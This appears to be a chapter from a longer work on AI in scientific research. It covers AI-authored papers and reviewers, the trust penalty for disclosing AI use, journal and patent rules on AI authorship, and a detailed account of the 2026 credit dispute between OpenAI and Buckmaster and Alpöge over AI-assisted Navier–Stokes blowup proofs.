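The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners built the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to generate an idea in machine learning, run the experiments and write the paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026) submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The organisers agreed in advance and told reviewers that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

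One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. It reported an idea that had not worked, which suited a workshop devoted to such results. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it. The team had planned to withdraw any AI paper that passed, to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such work.

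The standard was fairly low, as the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. The team's own reviewers thought one of the papers was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. People had also chosen the most promising output at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would have produced the same three papers but also others, at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would then have had to find the good paper among all of them.

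The account of the experiment later appeared in *Nature*, according to the bibliography of *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). The account has eight authors, all people, and the AI Scientist's paper is in the supplement. The system had produced a modest negative result, but building a system that could do so merited publication in *Nature*.

### A conference with AI authors

In October 2025 the Stanford computer scientist James Zou and colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. People could be co-authors and had to state how much the AI had done at each stage of the work. AI systems wrote the first reviews, and human experts then assessed the most promising papers. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

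Agents4Science made it acceptable to say openly that AI had led the research, but it had no human-led papers for comparison, so it cannot show whether reviewers treat AI-led work fairly. Contributors also had a reason to exaggerate the part AI played, so their statements about it need some caution. Researchers submitting to an ordinary journal may instead want to play it down.

### Newer comparisons

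Newer AI systems write better papers, but the reviewers are now often AI systems too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared 117 papers by three coding agents, and 102 by an automated system called FARS, with 200 human papers submitted to ICLR. An AI reviewer called SAR assessed them all, and the researchers turned its written recommendations into decisions.

| Source of the papers | Share SAR would accept |
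|---|---|
| People, accepted by ICLR | 76% |
| People, rejected by ICLR | 52% |
| Claude Code | 41% |
| FARS | 22% |
| Codex | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 5% |

Even the best agent's papers did worse than the human papers that ICLR had rejected. But SAR is a crude measure, since it would have accepted more than half of those rejected papers. Yamada and colleagues' automated reviewer had a similar problem. Its decisions matched the conference's about as well as human reviewers match one another, but it would have accepted about 45 per cent of rejected papers, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers in an earlier study.

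Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used software to detect AI text in ICLR papers and reviews from 2024 and 2025. Papers with signs of AI help received lower ratings on average. Ratings were higher in reviews with signs of AI help, by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 for AI-assisted ones. The larger difference for AI-assisted papers makes it look as if AI systems favour papers written with AI help.

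*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) notes that this apparent leniency disappeared in Sharma and colleagues' data once the quality of the papers was accounted for. Human reviewers also gave lower ratings to weak papers that contained AI text, but not to strong ones that did. Reviewers may have been prejudiced against AI text only when a paper gave them other reasons for doubt, or researchers who wrote weak papers may have used AI more carelessly. The AI text was not assigned at random, so it is impossible to tell from the records which explanation is right.

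### Guessing who wrote it

Hiding a text's source works only if reviewers cannot guess it, and for short texts they mostly cannot. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (*LLM or Human?*, 2026) showed 69 readers who knew machine learning three versions of abstracts from published papers: one by the original authors, one written by a language model and one edited by a model. The readers could not reliably tell the versions apart, although they were confident that they could.

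Readers still gave higher ratings to abstracts they guessed a person had written, but the versions they rated highest were written by a person and edited by AI. The researchers told half the study's participants which version was which. As Leysen and colleagues point out, these participants rated all three versions higher than those who had to guess. Labelling the abstracts honestly seems to have hurt ratings less than leaving readers to suspect AI, at least for abstracts from a small language model.

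In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked experts to accept or reject abstracts for an imaginary conference. Other experts had edited the abstracts from drafts written by humans or AI. The reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether a human or an AI had written the draft. Studies in other fields had similar results, though they are often very small. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, lists one with only eight experienced reviewers, who found it difficult to distinguish human from AI abstracts on shoulder and elbow surgery.

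An abstract is the easiest part of a paper to imitate. A reviewer who reads the whole paper can also look for mistakes in the experiments, which may be better evidence than the prose of whether a human or an AI produced the work.

### The penalty for admitting to AI use

People who admit to using AI tend to lose some trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, and trust fell in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed using AI. Saying that the AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked it, did not help.

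Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, so hiding it was even riskier than disclosing it. Schilke and Reimann think people regard work as less legitimate if a machine did something they expect to take human effort. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later study of the same effect, divides this reaction into parts: someone who admits to using AI seems less typical of the profession, then less committed and less authentic.

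The experiments did not test whether scientists distrust colleagues who use AI. The participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). They said how much they trusted a person or a firm, not whether a scientific result was right. A client has little to go on besides trust in the designer, but a mathematician who distrusts an author can still check the proof or run it through Lean.

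The effect is also not universal. *Man vs. machine* reports an experiment in eleven countries in which readers did not distrust blog posts about research when they knew AI had written them. Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study, most of whom had research experience, did not penalise honest labels either. Scientists may still think less of a colleague who relies on AI, even if they judge the work fairly. That could harm the colleague's career without affecting whether anyone accepts the result.

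As of November 2026, Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether a statement about AI use, on its own, changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They tested AI reviewers instead, using 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They varied only each paper's statement about AI use, from no use to a paper produced entirely by AI. Six AI models then wrote 23,652 reviews.

Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research advice made no significant difference to the ratings. All six reviewers gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer decides and only one paper admits to using an agent. Reviewers that significantly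 penalised this admission rejected 8 to 18 per cent of the papers they had accepted because of it, on top of those they would have rejected on a second review anyway.

These reviewers may have been reacting to more than the use of AI. Almost every statement that mentioned AI included a final sentence in which the authors took responsibility for the content, but the one describing a paper entirely by AI lacked it. A reviewer could reasonably worry that nobody had checked such a paper. The missing sentence cannot explain the lower ratings for the agent, because the statement about the agent included it.

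### Who discloses

Even a small penalty gives authors a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, in journals in early 2025, papers with statistical traces of AI text outnumbered those with a disclosure by roughly 40 to one. Disclosure is more common at AI conferences. At ICLR 2026, 64 per cent of submissions included a statement on AI use, and the 2027 conference requires one with every submission. Leysen and colleagues read 160 such statements. None said that the authors had used no AI, and 24 described an AI system doing research work largely on its own.

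*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that computer scientists think disclosure is more necessary when AI helped design or analyse the research than when it helped write it up, and less necessary when people were more involved. Many journals do not ask for this much detail. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, complains that several ask only a yes-or-no question, so an author who used AI to correct grammar gives the same answer as one who used it to interpret data. A reader who assumes that AI interpreted the data will then judge the first author unfairly.

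### Why journals bar AI authors

In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a few papers listed it as an author. By the end of January 2023, both *Nature* and *Science* had said they would not allow AI authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, took the same position in February. It reasoned that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, and that it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because it is not a legal entity.

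The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have made a substantial contribution to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to answer for the work. Some AI systems now do enough to meet the first two. The committee excludes them mainly because of the fourth condition, since a chatbot cannot be responsible for whether a paper is accurate and original.

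An AI system could therefore do nearly all the work on a paper without becoming its author. Zeilberger's computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad, would not qualify as an author under this rule. Under the same rule, a technician who runs every experiment but does not help with the paper belongs in the acknowledgements. Shapin found a similar division in Boyle's laboratory, where the gentleman vouched for results his assistants had produced. Whether accountability is also a good reason to refuse a machine credit is a separate question.

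The rule is practical because a journal that finds an error needs somebody to contact. *Using Artificial Intelligence for Scholarly Writing*, guidance for medical authors, also states that new tools do not shift an author's responsibilities. But a name on a paper doesn't guarantee that the person has checked it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or field but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that would take the two researchers at least several months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they checked. An author in that position could sincerely accept responsibility for the work without knowing whether it was correct.

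Journals also struggle to enforce the rule. In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) describe their experiment Project Rachel, in which an AI system published more than a dozen papers under its own identity. Google Scholar indexed the papers, other researchers cited them, and a journal editor invited the system to review someone else's paper.

Patents depend on who invented something, not who is accountable for it, but patent law has also excluded machines. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion under British law in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine applications in depth. In November 2025, the US patent office issued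 guidance that treats AI systems as tools and requires a human being to have conceived an invention for it to be patented. This replaced guidance from 2024, which required a person to have contributed significantly to an invention made with AI.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians wrote their own statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). About 60 researchers met at Leiden University in the Netherlands in September 2025, and a smaller group spent the next eight months drafting it. They released it on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its result on the unit distance problem. The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians worldwide, endorsed the declaration, and Terence Tao is among its supporters. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, counted more than 2,100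 signatures within nine days, and the total has since passed 4,400.

The declaration states that "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that nobody should give either to automated systems. Authors who use AI remain responsible for the correctness of the proof and for citing earlier work completely. Since language models often leave out their sources, the declaration asks authors to look for them, and to say so in the paper if they cannot find where an idea came from. Doing so would have helped with several of the disputed AI results on Erdős's problems.

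Besides authorship, the group was worried about journal editors receiving more AI proofs than they could check, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The declaration criticises companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can evaluate them, and insists that results still go through peer review. It also warns that these announcements overstate what the machine did and understate the earlier human work that made it possible, which is close to Channing and Ghosh's complaint about headlines.

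The declaration's position on responsibility is easy to defend for the same reasons as the journals' rule. Its position on credit is harder to apply because it rules out the machine but does not say which people should get credit when the human contribution was a single prompt. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what credit would even mean in that case. The declaration answers that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". This is fair to the many mathematicians whose work a model learned from, but there are far too many of them to list as authors.

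### Recording what the AI did

A more modest approach leaves the author list alone and keeps a better record of who did what. Many journals already use CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as having the idea, writing software and supervising. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied these records for 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each task than expected from earlier trends, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Individual researchers also took on a narrower range of tasks.

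This may mean that language models were doing work that co-authors used to do, though science also changed in other ways over the same years. The records cannot show whether this happened, because they list only human contributors. If an AI system takes over the data analysis, the record shows fewer people. A proposal called CRediT-AIR would add AI contributions to the record.

Vidal and Monperrus want to go further and give each AI system an identifier, which they call an AICID. It would work like an ORCID number, a permanent identifier that lets databases tell apart researchers with the same name. An AICID would lead to a public page showing which model the system uses, when it was created and who operates it. The operator would need an ORCID number, so every AI system would have a person responsible for it. Journals could then record an AI system's work openly, whether or not they accepted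 the system as an author.

It is less clear what an AICID would identify. A company may replace its model every few months, and the same model can run in thousands of separate systems. Vidal and Monperrus let the operator decide when a new version needs a new identifier. One operator could therefore build a long publication record under one identifier while another started a new record with every release, which would make their systems hard to compare.

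The larger difficulty is getting people to register their AI systems. Vidal and Monperrus tell publishers that they could use the identifiers to reject papers by AI systems automatically, but an author who expects this has a reason not to declare an AI system. The scheme would work best at journals that treat declared AI work no worse than other work. Even there, an operator could pass a machine off as a person by submitting its papers under a human name.

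## The 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that carried one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, had published closely related results, also obtained with AI. The proof checker Lean had checked the proofs on both sides, so there was little argument about their correctness. People argued about whether OpenAI had benefited from the pair's work, who deserved credit for the method, and whether OpenAI had answered the question mathematicians cared about.

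### Can a fluid reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid that cannot be compressed and has a density of 1, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side adds up the forces on it from pressure differences, friction and the outside force.

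Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity or "blowup". A blowup could come from the term (*u* · ∇)*u*, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change, so fast motion can make itself faster. Two simpler equations show why this multiplication matters. If a speed *v* grows at a rate equal to *v*, it keeps doubling but never becomes infinite. If it grows at a rate equal to *v*² and starts at 1, then *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity counters this growth by smoothing out differences in speed, and nobody knew which effect would be stronger. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer described it.

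The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Researchers often work on both in parallel, and they usually see a blowup in the Euler equations as a step towards one in Navier–Stokes.

The outside force matters because only two of the four statements in the official description of the problem allow one. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the description, and a proof of any one statement would count as a solution. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a pattern that repeats in every direction (B). Statements C and D say that in those same two settings, some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C could both be true, because fluids with no outside force might always stay smooth even if some force could make one break down. OpenAI proved C and D,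 which left A and B open.

### The method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Most researchers had been following an approach that Thomas Hou and Guo Luo introduced in 2013 for the Euler equations in a cylinder. It involves simulating a flow on a computer that seems to blow up, then proving that the simulation's errors are too small to change the outcome. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different route in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, using pure analysis and no computers. He developed this method with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid.

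Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the method using *N*(*u*) = *f* as shorthand for any such equation. Suppose that someone already has a smooth flow *u*₁ and the force that produces it, and adds a much finer ripple, *u*₂. The extra force needed is

*f*₂ = *N*(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − *N*(*u*₁)

The construction uses a ripple for which this difference is nearly zero. The existing flow then amplifies the ripple exponentially, so that the ripple dominates just before the blowup. Tao notes that the ripple hardly affects the larger flow. The ripple then amplifies an even finer one, and so on. Every stage is smooth, but the sum of infinitely many stages has a singularity.

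The extra forces also add up, and in the earlier results their total was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Suppose the ripples have frequencies of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the extra forces have sizes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The total force is at most 1/3, but a smooth force must also have well-behaved rates of change. Taking a rate of change multiplies the size of each extra force by its frequency. After doing this twice, every term has size 1, so the infinite sum doesn't converge. For the total to be smooth, the extra forces have to shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows.

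By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used the method to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant that kept the force smooth. It worked for the three-dimensional Euler equations and for two simpler fluid models, one of which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already dealt with. Tao thought it would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

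### From a rumour to two announcements

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, among other models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained the Euler result. They had verified it in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they began rewriting it so that other mathematicians could follow it.

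OpenAI gave its own chronology in its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and they decided to try the model on all the unsolved ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

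The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours produced a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to other groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising the proof in Lean.

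In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks as it speeds up. The equation's terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but nearly cancel, so the force needed to balance them remains smooth.

The rumour was wrong, at least about Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a force and believed they could handle a weaker form of viscosity, but had not solved the prize problem. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them on 6 September. The pair published their papers just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than they had planned, and Buckmaster apologised for one of them, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI published its proof the next day.

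### The offers of authorship

Both sides agree that OpenAI offered to coordinate the announcements and let the pair go first, and that it proposed a paper in which Buckmaster would present OpenAI's proof. They disagree about the terms and the tone.

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares the two accounts. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, first wrote to Alpöge that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". He offered to share everything, including the prompts, and added, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." Bubeck has confirmed a screenshot of the message is genuine. He and a colleague then spoke to Buckmaster by phone, without Alpöge on the call.

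According to Buckmaster, OpenAI suggested that he alone should write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that the company's model had found the proof. He says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck says the idea was for Buckmaster to be the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author on OpenAI's work. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Buckmaster and Alpöge's own papers.

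These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If both men were talking about the authorship of the Navier–Stokes paper, Bubeck may well have wanted Alpöge left off it without asking him to give up credit for Euler. But that would still have been a retreat from the promise in the first message that both of them would receive the accolades.

Buckmaster turned down the offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as it proposed. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports his claim that the reply was, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck admits making a remark like this and has apologised for it, but says he was asking why anyone would risk a career on unfounded accusations, and that he withdrew the remark immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly defended his staff's integrity.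 No independent investigator has tested either account.

They also disagree about whether the pair were independent academics. Buckmaster describes a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. Bubeck says the pair admitted to using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, and that he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy.

The offer was strange on either account, because OpenAI proposed making a mathematician who had neither found the proof nor read it its main author. Rewriting the proof so that people could understand it would have been valuable work, perhaps more valuable than finding it if Thurston was right about the aims of mathematics. But OpenAI would still have been giving credit for a discovery as part of a deal about publicity.

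Bubeck's phrase "very little human input" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later announcement. People chose the problems, decided when to move agents between them and arranged for groups to share their ideas. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as largely autonomous, and they may have been for long stretches, but managing them still took considerable human input. The team probably contributed little to the mathematics, since Bubeck says that nobody on it had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

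### Private drafts and training data

The most serious question is whether OpenAI's model learned anything from the pair's unpublished work. Buckmaster says they put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he asked whether the model had had access to them, OpenAI told him that it did not look up user data. He says he asked separately about training and got no answer.

OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was released, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identifying data removes names and similar details, which would protect a user's privacy but not necessarily an unpublished idea.

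The proofs are mixed evidence on whether OpenAI's model absorbed the pair's argument. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that, according to Bubeck, the model solved the Euler problem by completely different means from the pair's. If the model had absorbed their argument, one might expect it to have found their Euler result, which includes a force, rather than a different result without one. However, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to theirs.

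Buckmaster found the use of a force suspicious because very few people worked on that version of the problem. He alleges that OpenAI concentrated on it after hearing about the pair's work. However, statements C and D of the official problem include a force, and OpenAI says it gave these to some of its agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also already published their method, so both sides could have drawn on the same papers, as the rediscoverers of Mendel's laws probably did. This would explain the similarity without a leak, but it doesn't rule one out.

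Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on secure computers without live web access. His account answers the charge of spying better than the question about training. According to TNW, it is still unclear which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain. No public finding or settlement appears to have resolved the question by early December.

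Full disclosure might not settle the dispute. If the drafts were ineligible for training, that would largely clear OpenAI. But if they were in the training data, it would still be hard to show that they had made a difference, for the same reasons that mathematicians could not trace the sources of earlier AI solutions to Erdős's problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that, in practice, researchers need to know whether they can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who compete with the company that supplies their tools have reason to be careful.

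### Four claims to credit

It helps to list who announced what. All the results in the table are for fluids without walls.

| Equations | Outside force | First announced by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler (one version) | Rough | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | 2023 |
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September 2026 |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 |
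| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November 2026 |

Credit for the method is the least disputed. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see the problem solved and that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The European Mathematical Society (2026) stressed that OpenAI's solution followed a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and a third mathematician, Fan Zheng.

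OpenAI was less generous with credit. It cited the three mathematicians' work in its paper but named none of them in the announcement that most people would read. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, complained that the AI had not properly cited the people who developed the whole approach, and asked whether anyone at OpenAI had thought to request a literature review.

Fefferman's judgement is persuasive, at least for the forced problem. Gowers proposed, for the unit distance proof, that a hint is worth more when it would have been hard to guess. The hint to use the force and build the flow from ever finer ripples was hard to guess, because most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem. But the strategy still had to be turned into a proof, and its inventors had failed for several years to make it work with a smooth force. Martínez-Zoroa seemed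 to see it this way too. He told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to finish the work themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

Credit for the Euler result with a smooth force belongs to Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI accepted their priority, although its agents' result was stronger in one respect. The agents proved that a blowup can happen with no force, which also proves the smooth-force case because zero is a smooth force. OpenAI was still right to concede, because the pair had verified their result in Lean before OpenAI's effort began, and they published first. Unlike Adams's claim to Neptune, theirs holds under both the eureka view of discovery and Arago's rule about publication.

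Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof itself is harder to assign. OpenAI put its own name on the paper, and the European Mathematical Society noted that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The byline shows which company was responsible, but not whether the proof's new ideas came from the agents, the staff or earlier publications. A provenance record could show much of this, and OpenAI already has 2.7 million messages from which to compile one. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

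OpenAI's remaining contribution was its decision to devote computing power to the problem. Its executives put the cost of solving it in the millions of dollars. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used an internal model, which may have cost more or less to run.

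Without this decision there would have been no proof on 5 September, and OpenAI's staff chose well when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. But the idea of trying came from a rumour. Altman confirmed that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved one of the problems and wondered whether its own could too. A belief that somebody has just solved a problem is useful, even when it is false, because it suggests that the effort will not be wasted. Scientists usually thank funders in the acknowledgements, and funding this proof does not seem to deserve more credit than that.

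The priority rule gives nearly all the credit to whoever finishes first. A company that hears a rumour and can spend millions of dollars in a few days can therefore overtake people who have worked on a problem for years. The natural defence is to hide unfinished work or publish it too soon, the two bad habits that Merton attributed to rivalry. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks improving their papers, but released them in a state that embarrassed them.

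### The version without a force

Mathematicians also disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. Most experts write the Navier–Stokes problem without the outside force, assuming it doesn't affect whether a fluid can blow up. Scientific American reported that some might therefore see the solution as a loophole, particularly since nobody knew whether the proof could work without the force.

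The objection has two good replies. First, Fefferman, who wrote the problem, deliberately included the forced version and accepted that it had been solved. Second, the force in OpenAI's proof stays smooth, and the infinite speed comes from the fluid's own motion rather than from an infinitely hard push. But the critics had a point about what people had hoped to learn. Fefferman himself said that a blowup without walls is more interesting because then "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff", and one can say the same about a blowup without a force.

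Other researchers were already working on the unforced version. On 7 September, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had released a numerical candidate for an unforced Euler blowup, but they had not yet proved that a true solution existed close to it. Tao called the timing sheer coincidence and noted that they had used language models mainly for secondary tasks, such as searching the literature.

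On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they found an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. The approximate solution repeats its shape at ever smaller scales as the blowup approaches. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations.

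The new proof largely ended the argument about a loophole, because it shows that statements A and B are false. It also changed the argument about credit, because it follows one of the routes that most experts had expected, closer to Hou and Luo's approach than to the cascade of ripples. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim to credit for the forced problem, but a weaker one for the unforced version, which many mathematicians cared about more.

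The pair again published in a hurry. Tao described the Navier–Stokes paper as technically readable but in need of more work, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, quotes Buckmaster's explanation that "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting". The paper came with about 600,000 lines of Lean. The formal proof assumes that a particular numerical profile exists, and Faisal reported the next day that the pair had not yet released the profile. They had published only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Other people can use the hash to confirm later that nobody has changed the file, so it protects the pair's priority, as anagrams did for seventeenth-century scientists. They cannot use it to check the calculation.

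### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They included Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao. Tao (2026) reproduced the text under the same title and regretted that the group had not had time to consult other mathematicians, as the drafters of the Leiden Declaration had done.

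The medallists objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, and argued that the goals of the companies and of mathematicians were "severely misaligned". They did not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes. In their account, solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The solution was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and an AI system that produces solutions very quickly may not provide that understanding.

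The medallists also complained that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or full citation of earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. They said ideas conceived by AI would "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them. They accepted that AI could help mathematics and called for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society, but did not propose any particular rule.

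Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, explained his concern in an interview with China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊, *数学在被毁灭？*, 2026). Two friends had told him that mathematicians complaining about AI proofs were like labourers complaining about mechanical diggers. He replied that the comparison should be with an archaeological site, where a digger is faster but may destroy the objects people are digging for.

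The comparison is not quite right, because an AI proof leaves its ideas intact for mathematicians to study, as they did with the unit distance result. But it may take away the reward for finding those ideas independently and the training people get from trying. Thurston saw something similar in his own field when his theorems drove other mathematicians away.

Tao's signature attracted attention because he had long been optimistic about AI. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Tao now wrote that the situation had become much worse, and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. In the same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

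More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September, but some prominent mathematicians declined. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faced a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve, but he objected to making understanding the only proper goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that end. Others, including Gowers, lean towards wanting to solve problems and seeking understanding as a means to do so, and he did not want to tell this second group that their temperament was wrong. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, disclosed that OpenAI had given him free access to its models but had never paid him.

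The computational biologist Lior Pachter criticised the declaration on different grounds. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), he agreed with the medallists about the companies but denied that mathematicians live up to the goals the medallists described. They had written that their profession nurtures students and ideas with great care, which Pachter thought was plainly untrue. He also found it ironic that they had criticised rushed announcements in a rushed statement of their own.

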